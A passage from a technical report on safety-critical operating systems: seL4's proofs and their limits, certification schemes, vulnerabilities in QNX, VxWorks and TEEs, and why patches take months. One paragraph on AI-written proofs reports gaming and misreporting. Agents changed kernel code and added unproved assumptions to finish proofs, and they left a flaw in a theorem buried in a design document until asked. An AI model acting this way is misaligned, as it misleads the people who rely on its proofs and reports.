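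NVIDIA's engineers know their chips better than any outsider and may find integration mistakes that a general assessor would miss. Standards committees also need people with this knowledge, and they include members from other companies and countries. ANAB (2026) says its accreditation independently verifies the laboratory's competence, consistency and impartiality. This is a reason to trust the laboratory's procedures, but ANAB does not certify the robots that the laboratory inspects.

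NVIDIA's main reply is that an outside agency issues the final certificate. That agency can ask for more evidence or refuse. According to NVIDIA, six agencies, including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions, recognise the laboratory as part of their certification process.

The protection this gives depends on how much the agency checks for itself. NVIDIA tells customers that they will not have to reassess the platform "from scratch", which saves money because outside agencies have already examined parts of it. But an agency that also accepts the laboratory's conclusions unchecked could repeat the laboratory's mistakes. NVIDIA and ANAB do not say in their announcements how often an agency has rejected or corrected one of the laboratory's inspections. The warehouse vehicle's maker should ask the agency which of the laboratory's findings it will check again, and whether it will test the finished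 vehicle.

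## What mathematical proofs of kernels establish

A mathematical proof can establish what a kernel's code does for any input and any order of events, whereas testing shows only how the kernel behaves in the situations the testers tried. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. The developers of seL4 finished the first such proof for the code of an operating-system kernel on 29 July 2009.

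The proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the code does only what its specification allows. The specification precisely describes what each system call does.

### One system call, from specification to machine code

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, a token that the program cannot forge. Suppose the detector in the warehouse vehicle asks the kernel to add a page to its address space. The proof covers this call at four levels:

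1. The abstract specification gives the result. The kernel maps the page with no more rights than the detector's capability grants. Without a capability for that page, the call fails.
2. The design gives the procedure, including how the kernel finds the capability and which records it updates. Proving that the design matches the specification rules out a faulty procedure, such as one that maps the page but keeps no record of it, so that the kernel could not remove it later.
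3. The C code adds pointers, arrays and fixed-size numbers. Proving that it matches the design rules out buffer overflows and other memory errors.
4. The machine code is what the processor runs. An automatic tool proves that it matches the C code, which rules out compiler errors in the kernel.

If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, the result is

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(design) ⊆ B(specification)

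A rule that holds for every behaviour in the specification therefore also holds for the running kernel. But the specification itself could be flawed and, for example, let any program map any page. The developers therefore also proved three security properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) summarise. These are integrity and confidentiality, in the sense used earlier for TEEs, and availability, which here means only that a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

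This kind of availability depends mainly on how seL4 handles memory. When the kernel creates an object for a program, the program has to supply the memory from its own share, so the detector cannot use up memory that belongs to the stop controller. This does not guarantee that deadlines are met.

### Size and effort

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, report that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, not counting reusable tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, cite about 20 person-years, which probably includes those tools.

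According to Heiser, the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size. The part of Linux that NVIDIA expects a typical product to use has about 1.8 million lines, some 200 times as many as seL4. If the specification grew in proportion, a proof would take 200² times the 11 person-years for seL4, or 440,000 person-years. Splitting the code into 200 equal and independent modules would divide that by 200, leaving 2,200 person-years. Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original.

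### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs for each version of the kernel, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* adds two results from 2026. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the processors with a proof down to machine code. In the table, MCS is the kernel version for mixed-criticality systems, and it can limit each thread's processor time. A dash means these pages list no completed proof.

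| Processor and version | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | Yes | – |
| 64-bit Arm, MCS | In progress | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | Yes | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the optimised path for short messages | – | – |

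Most of the robot and vehicle computers described earlier use 64-bit Arm processors, for which the Foundation's reference board is an NVIDIA Jetson TX2. A maker who chooses that board gets proved memory isolation but no proved time budgets. In Heiser's example of what time budgets are for, a control loop needs 20 ms of processor time in every 100 ms, and an Ethernet driver has to interrupt it to avoid losing packets. If the driver may use only 2 microseconds in every 10, the loop still gets 80% of the processor and finishes in about 20 / 0.8 = 25 ms.

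All of these proofs also assume a single core. A warehouse vehicle that gives Linux three cores and the stop controller a fourth would need a multicore version of the kernel, which has no proof. The existing multicore version lets only one core at a time run kernel code, and researchers at UNSW Sydney found that this locking can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. They favour running a separate kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of that design for the third quarter of 2028.

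The analysis of the kernel's longest execution times, described earlier for the ARM11, is out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Designers using current Arm chips therefore have to rely on measurements. Heiser reports that the team has repeated the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the results hold:

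- The hardware works as its formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, as is the code that manages caches and stored address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices with direct memory access are absent or behave correctly.

People have to check these conditions by other means and can make mistakes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), for example, fixed a crash in cache management that also affected versions with proofs.

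The assumption about devices matters most for a machine with an AI accelerator. The vehicle relies on an SMMU to confine the detector's GPU. None of the proofs covers the kernel's SMMU code, so they rule out a stray write by the detector's program but not by its GPU.

A wrong configuration can also remove the protection. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a developer who downloads seL4 may not get a verified kernel, because some versions have no proof. A verified kernel also does not guarantee an isolated system. If the designer gives the detector a capability for the stop controller's memory, the kernel will correctly allow the detector to overwrite it. A further proof covers the program that hands out capabilities at startup on one 32-bit Arm board, but the designer still has to choose the right ones.

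### Timing leaks and time protection

Functional correctness holds however long each instruction takes, because the processor specification leaves out time. The confidentiality proof also leaves out time, so it covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not what a program can learn by measuring delays.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how a program can leak information through the cache. A spying program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then times how long it takes to read each piece of its data back. A slow read means the other program displaced that piece, which reveals which part of memory the other program used. If the part used depends on a secret key, the timings reveal something about the key.

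Time protection closes this channel with three measures:

1. The kernel gives each program its own part of the caches outside the core.
2. When it switches programs, it resets the caches and other hidden state inside the core.
3. It waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next program, because the reset takes longer when the previous program has changed more data.

If the switch starts at time T₀ and can take at most W, the next program starts only when the clock reaches T₀ + W. For example, if a switch takes between 5 and 30 microseconds, every switch has to last 30 microseconds. The method therefore needs a reliable value for W, and current Arm chips lack this kind of execution-time limit.

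Dividing the cache also keeps the detector from displacing the stop controller's data. But none of the three measures limits traffic to main memory, so the attack on a single memory bank described earlier could still work against a kernel with time protection.

Researchers built time protection into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors in 2019, then moved it to RISC-V. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, reported a proof of time protection for a simplified model, but the team had not yet connected it to the kernel's existing proofs. That work was still under way in September 2026, after a change of approach that removed most of the conflicts with those proofs. Sison writes in the abstract of the July talk that the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so a chip that does not meet the contract could still leak information.

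### How Common Criteria levels compare

Buyers of secure products more often ask for a Common Criteria evaluation. Under this international scheme, the vendor states what the product protects and against whom, a licensed laboratory examines it, and a national authority issues the certificate. Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, not how much the product protects. A plus sign marks requirements beyond the level. The examples are the vendors' own statements.

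| Level | What it requires of the design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EAL5 | A description in a notation with fixed rules | PikeOS, SYSGO's RTOS and hypervisor (EAL5+) |
| EAL6 | The same in more depth, plus a mathematical model of the security policy | Huawei's HongMeng kernel (EAL6+) |
| EAL7 | A mathematical description, with proof that the design matches the required functions | ProvenCore, the trusted operating system tried in French vehicle units |

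Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the source code, so seL4's proof goes further in that respect. But an evaluation is broader, because the laboratory also tries to break into the product and checks the user instructions and how the vendor delivers updates. Neither approach normally covers whether tasks meet their deadlines.

### Proofs written by AI agents

The effort needed to prove a kernel correct fell sharply in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, correct. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, not many fewer than seL4 had in 2009. The two researchers took 102 days, including the time to develop their method, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines long.

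The result covers several things that seL4's proofs assume or exclude. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and includes the startup code, address translation, a disk with direct memory access and eight cores running at once. One theorem is that after a user types `echo hello world`, the only output the user can see is "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program supplied with it, and an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

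The theorem limits what the system may output but does not require any output, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it. For a stop controller, this is the most important omission. The proof also does not rule out leaks between programs, and it assumes a particular model of how cores share memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their hardware model with an emulator, a real board and a simulated processor, but such tests cannot cover every case.

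The agents completed proofs well but were poor at choosing what to prove. When one could not finish a proof because of a bug it had not noticed, it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. Another produced a theorem about recovery after a power failure, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed a fresh disk at every restart. The proof checker accepted it because the argument was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

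Agents also make proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6's source code alters the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs, but an agent could repair them within several hours. For a vehicle kernel that needs security updates for 15 years, easier maintenance may matter more than the effort required for the first proof.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) went further down the stack, to the processor. In five weeks, one researcher directed a small group of agents that worked from application code, through a verified compiler and a small control program, to a RISC-V processor design ready for manufacture. Hickey reserved human attention for the designs and the statements to be proved, and no person reviewed the proofs.

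Zhang and colleagues tested a much smaller model, which a company could run on its own computers, on 660 theorems from seL4 itself. The model proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a smaller selection of theorems. People had already stated and proved all 660 theorems, and the model received the relevant definitions and previously proved results. The test therefore measures how well the model can help with routine proof work, not whether it could verify a new kernel.

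### Verified kernels in products

The clearest commercial example of seL4 in use is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which, according to Heiser, has used it in production cars since the ONVO L60 in 2024. Developers have also used it in drones, and at a hacking conference in 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone running seL4. Nobody succeeded, but a single event with a limited number of attackers is weak evidence compared with the proof.

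Other projects are at an earlier stage. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, the engineering company DornerWorks presented a version of a small throwable reconnaissance robot that uses seL4. Another team had prototypes of ROS 2 on seL4 for military ground vehicles. ABB reported on evaluating the kernel for equipment that protects power and transport systems. It wants to update ordinary software on this equipment without recertifying the safety functions.

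Most makers still choose certified kernels without such proofs, partly because building the rest of an operating system around seL4 is hard. Heiser writes that most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 now reduce that work. One of them, LionsOS, can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, though Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices.

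The other reason is that a proof does not replace the safety manual and development records behind a certificate like QNX's. Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, presented a safety manual at the summit as a step towards certified products. A panel there said that authorities will not require proofs until the tools and suppliers are mature, and that companies will not invest in proofs until someone requires them.

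The draft standard for operating systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now includes formal verification as a way to meet its requirements, after Andronick submitted three proposals. Under the earlier draft, the supplier of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The standard is not final, and it concerns security, so a carmaker would still need separate evidence for ISO 26262.

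## Defects found in certified and trusted software

Software with a safety certificate or a reputation for strong security can still contain serious defects. Researchers and vendors have reported flaws in QNX, VxWorks and several trusted execution environments (TEEs). Some of the QNX flaws let an ordinary program crash the kernel that a stop controller depends on.

### Reading the same value twice

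A kernel often reads data from a program's memory, such as the size of a message. In a double-fetch bug, the kernel reads the same value twice, and the program can change it in between. Suppose the detector in the warehouse vehicle passes a message to a kernel that has set aside 128 bytes for it:

1. The kernel reads the message's size, 100 bytes, and accepts it.
2. Another thread of the detector changes the size to 10,000.
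3. The kernel reads the size again and copies 10,000 bytes, overwriting its own data.

The remedy is to copy the value once and use only the copy, just as the stop controller should do with messages from Linux.

*ISOLATOS* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these bugs are hard to find in an RTOS. Linux normally reads a program's memory through special copying functions, which bug-finding tools can look for. RTOS kernels often read it directly to save time, so their developers may not notice that a value comes from a program. Most commercial RTOSes are also closed-source, which rules out tools that need the source code.

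The IsolatOS tool switches on a processor feature that stops the kernel from reading programs' memory, so every such read causes a fault. The tool records the address and the system call in progress, lets the read finish, and turns the protection back on to catch the next one. Two reads of the same address during one system call indicate a possible double fetch.

An older method reports any two reads of the same memory that happen close together. This works badly in an RTOS, where an urgent thread can interrupt a system call and read that memory for an unrelated reason. When the researchers imitated the method on QNX, 87.7% of its reports were false alarms, and it slowed programs by a factor of 79 on average, compared with about 1.5 for IsolatOS.

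### Counts for QNX, VxWorks and seL4

The tool found 43 flaws, and the vendors confirmed most of them:

| Product | Flaws | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| QNX 6.6 and 7.0 | 37 | 31 can crash the system, and 6 let a program gain privileges |
| QNX 8.0 | 2 | No known security impact |
| VxWorks 7 | 3 | One lets a remote attacker run code, one leaks information, and one has no known impact |
| seL4 | 1 | No security impact, according to its developers |

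The most serious VxWorks flaw was already public, although the abstract describes all 43 flaws as previously unknown. The counts cannot be used to rank the products, because the tool covers only the system calls that the testers exercise, and some VxWorks calls are undocumented.

BlackBerry has fixed the 37 flaws in the older QNX versions. They share one entry, CVE-2021-32025, in the public CVE catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, so a buyer who compared vendors by counting entries would count all 37 as one. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2021-32025 Detail* lists QNX OS for Safety 1.0.0 to 1.0.2 and 2.0.0 to 2.0.1 among the affected products.

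Across the same nine test programs, IsolatOS reported 61 double fetches in QNX 6.6, 53 in 7.0 and 3 in 8.0. This is independent evidence that the 8.0 kernel has fewer bugs of this kind, but it isn't evidence about other kinds.

Such bugs rarely cause trouble by accident because the value has to change in the brief gap between two reads. In the QNX flaw that Cao and colleagues exploited, that gap lasted about 125 processor cycles, or roughly 60 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. They still reported a 76% success rate, after 12 attempts on average, and gained full administrator rights. They also found a flaw that could disrupt the QNX system in a recent German car, but withheld the details.

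The seL4 bug does not contradict the kernel's proof. The bug is in a debugging component, and the paper does not state whether the tested version had a proof. It probably did not, because the verified versions of seL4 leave out debugging features. The proofs also assume a single core, and seL4 keeps interrupts off during most of its work. With one core and interrupts off, no other program can change the value between the two reads.

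### Four QNX kernel flaws published in 2026

BlackBerry disclosed four more flaws in the QNX kernel in 2026. An attacker needs to run a program on the device to exploit any of them.

| Flaw | Cause | Possible effect | Special privilege needed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-8090 | The kernel follows an empty pointer | Kernel crash | None | 13 January |
| CVE-2026-0515 | The kernel does not check a call's parameters properly | Kernel crash | None | 14 July |
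| CVE-2026-4017 | Data overflows a buffer in a tracing call | Leaked or altered data, or a kernel crash | None | 14 July |
| CVE-2026-4018 | A value in a tracing call can change between check and use | Leaked or altered data, or a kernel crash | Permission to trace | 14 July |

NVD's *CVE-2026-4017 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-4018 Detail* describe the two tracing flaws. Tracing records what the kernel does so that developers can study its timing.

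All four flaws affect versions 7.0 and 7.1 of the standard QNX platform and releases of QNX OS for Safety. For the January flaw, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists safety releases up to 2.0.2, 2.1.4 and 2.2.7 as affected. For CVE-2026-0515, GCVE (2026) lists releases up to 2.0.3, 2.1.5 and 2.2.8. A maker who moved from 2.2.7 to 2.2.8 to fix the first flaw therefore had to update again six months later. OffSeq, a security company that republishes these records, also lists safety releases 2.0.3 and 2.2.8 in *CVE-2026-4017* (2026) and *CVE-2026-4018* (2026).

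None of these records lists version 8.0. In GCVE's two records, any version not listed counts as unaffected, so BlackBerry is in effect reporting that 8.0 does not have those flaws. That is a good reason to prefer 8.0 for a new design, but it does not help the owner of a vehicle that shipped with version 7.1 and has ten years of service ahead.

CVE-2026-0515 is in SchedGet(), a call that returns a thread's scheduling settings. Cao and colleagues had exploited a double fetch in the same call. BlackBerry fixed the double fetch, but later safety releases still accepted parameters that could crash the kernel. The fix evidently did not lead to a review that caught this second flaw.

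### How a crash defeats freedom from interference

If the maker of the warehouse vehicle runs the detector and the stop controller as processes on QNX 7.1, page tables keep the detector out of the stop controller's memory, and priorities keep it from taking the controller's processor time. But the detector needs to make system calls, which run kernel code that both programs depend on. If a call with bad parameters crashes the kernel, the crash also takes down the stop controller, the motor driver and the manager that would have restarted them.

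A single such call therefore breaks freedom from interference, even though the detector never accessed the controller's memory. In principle, a bug in the detector's own software could produce the same bad parameters without an attacker.

Something outside the kernel then has to stop the vehicle, as after a hypervisor crash. Motor electronics, for example, can do this by braking when commands stop arriving, but the vehicle keeps driving if they repeat the last command instead.

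A hypervisor reduces the exposure. When the detector runs in a Linux virtual machine, its system calls go to the Linux kernel, so an attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine before calling the QNX kernel directly. Makers who run neural networks directly under QNX avoid needing a second operating system but do not have this barrier.

### An image decoder that failed in its own process

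CVE-2025-2474 is a flaw in the software that QNX 7.0, 7.1 and 8.0 use to decode PCX, an old image format. According to GCVE (2025), a manipulated image could let an attacker crash the process that uses the decoder or run code inside it. The microkernel design works as intended here because the kernel and the other processes keep their own memory. In the warehouse vehicle, the stop controller could therefore keep running and brake.

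CISA rated the technical impact of this flaw "total" and that of the two kernel-crash flaws in GCVE's records "partial". That ranking makes sense for general security work, because running code gives an attacker more control than causing a crash. For the warehouse vehicle, however, the kernel flaws are worse, because the vehicle loses its stop controller if the kernel crashes but only some camera images if the image decoder fails. A safety engineer therefore cannot use general severity ratings to decide which patch to install first.

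The two kinds of flaw can also be combined. An attacker who uses an image to take over the decoder can then run code on the device, which is necessary to exploit the kernel flaws. On QNX 7.1, a remote attack could therefore start in a well-isolated process and crash the kernel.

Zero Day Initiative's *BlackBerry QNX KEV File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the current process if a user opens a malicious file.

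### BadAlloc and URGENT/11

BadAlloc is a group of flaws in the memory-allocation code of many RTOSes and libraries. When a program requests memory for several items, the allocator multiplies the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for the variable that holds it, it wraps around to a smaller number. With 32-bit numbers, for example, 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes need just over 4 GB, but the calculation gives 65,536 bytes, which is enough for only one item. The program then writes past the end of that space and overwrites other data.

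QNX had the BadAlloc flaw in its C library, which almost every program uses. According to CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021), the affected products included QNX OS for Safety 1.0 and 1.0.1 and the earlier Safe Kernel. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed to control the numbers in a memory allocation request, which was possible over a network if the device was exposed. CISA knew of no attacks at the time.

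Separate address spaces help less against a flaw in a shared library. The detector and the stop controller each have their own copy of the faulty code, so the same kind of bad input could cause both to fail. The input is less likely to reach the stop controller if the controller strictly limits the messages it accepts.

BlackBerry disclosed the problem on 17 August 2021, almost four months after Microsoft described BadAlloc. SC Magazine's *BadAlloc flaws in BlackBerry QNX RTOS impacts health care critical infrastructure* cites a Politico report that BlackBerry at first denied its products were affected and did not know how many organisations used them. Embedded software often reaches a machine through several suppliers, so the operating system's vendor may not know which owners to warn.

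URGENT/11, a set of eleven flaws in VxWorks' network software, affected VxWorks from version 6.5 onwards but not the editions designed for safety certification, according to Armis, the security company that found the flaws. CERT NZ's *'Urgent 11' vulnerabilities in VxWorks operating systems*, a notice from New Zealand's computer emergency team, adds that version 3 of a multicore edition for aircraft might be affected, though its certified variant was not. Certified editions often leave out features to reduce the amount of code that needs evidence. This may have protected VxWorks' users, whereas QNX's faulty library was part of the safety product itself.

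### Flaws in TEEs and attacks on chips

TEEs can contain the same programming errors as kernels. Cao and colleagues point out that double fetches can also occur in TEEs and hypervisors, because both read data from less trusted software. A 2020 survey by Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues examined TrustZone systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, NVIDIA and Linaro and found critical flaws in several of them. Some also lacked defences that ordinary operating systems had used for years, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

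Attackers can also target the chip underneath. The access they need varies widely:

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting bugs in TrustZone software | A program on the main operating system, often with kernel privileges | Reading or changing protected data |
| CLKSCREW (2017), on a phone | Control of the Linux kernel | A secret key from the secure world, and unauthorised code running in it |
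| Boot ROM flaw in NVIDIA's older Tegra chips (2018) | A cable to the device's USB port | Bypassing secure boot |
| Voltage attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer (2023) | The opened computer and wires on its circuit board | Administrator access to the computer's software and data |

CLKSCREW caused calculation errors in the secure world without physical access to the chip. It used Linux's control over the processor's clock and voltage to push the chip beyond its limits. A design such as RT-TEE, which checks frequency changes before allowing them, could block some attacks of this type.

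The Tegra flaw defeated the first stage of secure boot, and NVIDIA could not repair chips already in use because boot ROM code is permanent. The Tesla attack briefly lowered the supply voltage to cause a processor error during startup.

An attacker can get physical access by buying a used warehouse vehicle and opening it at leisure. If every vehicle of that model shares one secret key, extracting it could help the attacker impersonate the rest over the network. Giving each vehicle a separate key limits the attacker to the key of the vehicle they opened.

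### Faster discovery with AI

AI systems now find vulnerabilities in widely used software that human reviewers had missed for years. Red Hat describes two examples. In late 2025 and early 2026, an autonomous system from the company AISLE found several flaws in OpenSSL and curl, which many devices use for network communication. In April 2026, an Anthropic researcher using the coding tool Claude Code found a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, one of five possible vulnerabilities in the same batch.

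Red Hat's security team then checked how the five would affect its own products. It rated two as low severity and two as moderate, and considered the fifth a stability bug in a feature it did not ship. At least two of the five could crash the whole kernel. Red Hat sells supported versions of Linux, so it benefits if customers believe they need experts to sort such reports. Its examples still support the point that a raw count of AI findings overstates the danger to any one product.

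The ratings would differ for a robot or vehicle. Three of the five flaws require the Linux kernel's file-sharing service, which a well-configured vehicle would not run. But a kernel crash that Red Hat rates as moderate would stop any control loop running under Linux.

The evidence for a similar rise in RTOS discoveries is weaker. GCVE lists the source of discovery as unknown for the two QNX flaws that can only crash the kernel, and IsolatOS does not use AI. However, closed source code offers limited protection. Cao and colleagues found 39 flaws in three versions of the QNX kernel using only the compiled code. If AI tools make compiled programs easier to analyze, more people will be able to do this work.

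### Why a patch takes months

A safety certificate applies to a particular version, so a fix for a certified kernel sets off much of the original work again:

1. The vendor reproduces the flaw, corrects it and looks for side effects.
2. It repeats the affected tests, updates the safety manual and gives the assessor the new evidence.
3. The machine's maker checks that the vehicle still meets the manual's conditions and repeats its own tests, including those for timing.
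4. The owner installs the update, usually while the machine is out of service.

Even the first two steps can take months. Cao and colleagues agreed with BlackBerry to wait 150 days before publishing because the automotive and energy industries are complex. They report that VxWorks received a patch within 90 days. The public notice of the file-parsing flaw that Zero Day Initiative described came 135 days after the report to BlackBerry.

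The last two steps can take much longer. CISA warns that some manufacturers have to develop and test their own patches, and that installing an RTOS update may mean sending the device away to have its memory chips replaced. About 18 months after URGENT/11 was disclosed, Armis's *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices still had no patch. According to SecurityWeek's *Vast Majority of OT Devices Affected by Urgent/11 Vulnerabilities Still Unpatched*, the figure comes from Armis's own database of device behaviour. Armis sells products that monitor unpatched devices, and its customers may not represent industry as a whole, but even if the true figure were much lower, most devices would still have been unpatched.

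Faster discovery makes this delay matter more. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's maker can retest and release its safety software every six months. A fix that arrives at a random time waits three months on average and up to six, whether a person took a year to find the flaw or an AI system took an hour. Finding more flaws adds more fixes to each release but does not make the release happen sooner.

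Owners must therefore choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version whose certification evidence is incomplete. An uncertified emergency patch could introduce a timing error that affects every vehicle, while the flaw matters only if somebody can reach it. In the meantime, the maker can make the flaw harder to reach. For CVE-2026-4018, it can withdraw the tracing permission from programs that do not need it. For the flaws that can be exploited without special privileges, it can remove unnecessary network services and keep untrusted programs off the QNX kernel.

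### Recalls and accidents

The records for the four 2026 kernel flaws contain no reports of attacks. Documented accidents that investigators traced to a defect in an RTOS, hypervisor or TEE are also hard to find. In the best-known cases, these products were involved but not clearly shown to be the cause.

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after the remote attack on the Jeep Cherokee. The attackers entered the car's infotainment unit, which ran QNX, through a service that the maker had left open to the mobile network. They then replaced the software on a second chip, which accepted unsigned code and could send messages to the steering and brakes. Closing the port or checking signatures could have stopped them, but a certified kernel would not have, because the attack did not rely on a kernel flaw.

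In 1997, the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft kept restarting on the surface of Mars because of a priority inversion under VxWorks. The kernel was working as configured. VxWorks offered priority inheritance, but it was turned off for the lock involved, and engineers fixed the problem by turning it on from Earth.

The most disputed case concerns a fatal crash of a Toyota Camry in 2007. An expert witness told an Oklahoma jury that corrupted memory could stop a task in the car's throttle computer without the monitoring software reacting. The jury held Toyota liable in 2013. Toyota rejected the expert's explanation, and an earlier NASA study had found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, though it could not rule one out.

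Kernel failures may be more common than the few public cases suggest. A crash can erase the evidence in the kernel's memory. In recall notices, companies often attribute a fault to a "software error" without naming the component, and they usually settle claims in private. If investigators identified and published the cause of one kernel failure in 50, there would be about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of 30 such failures had a published cause.
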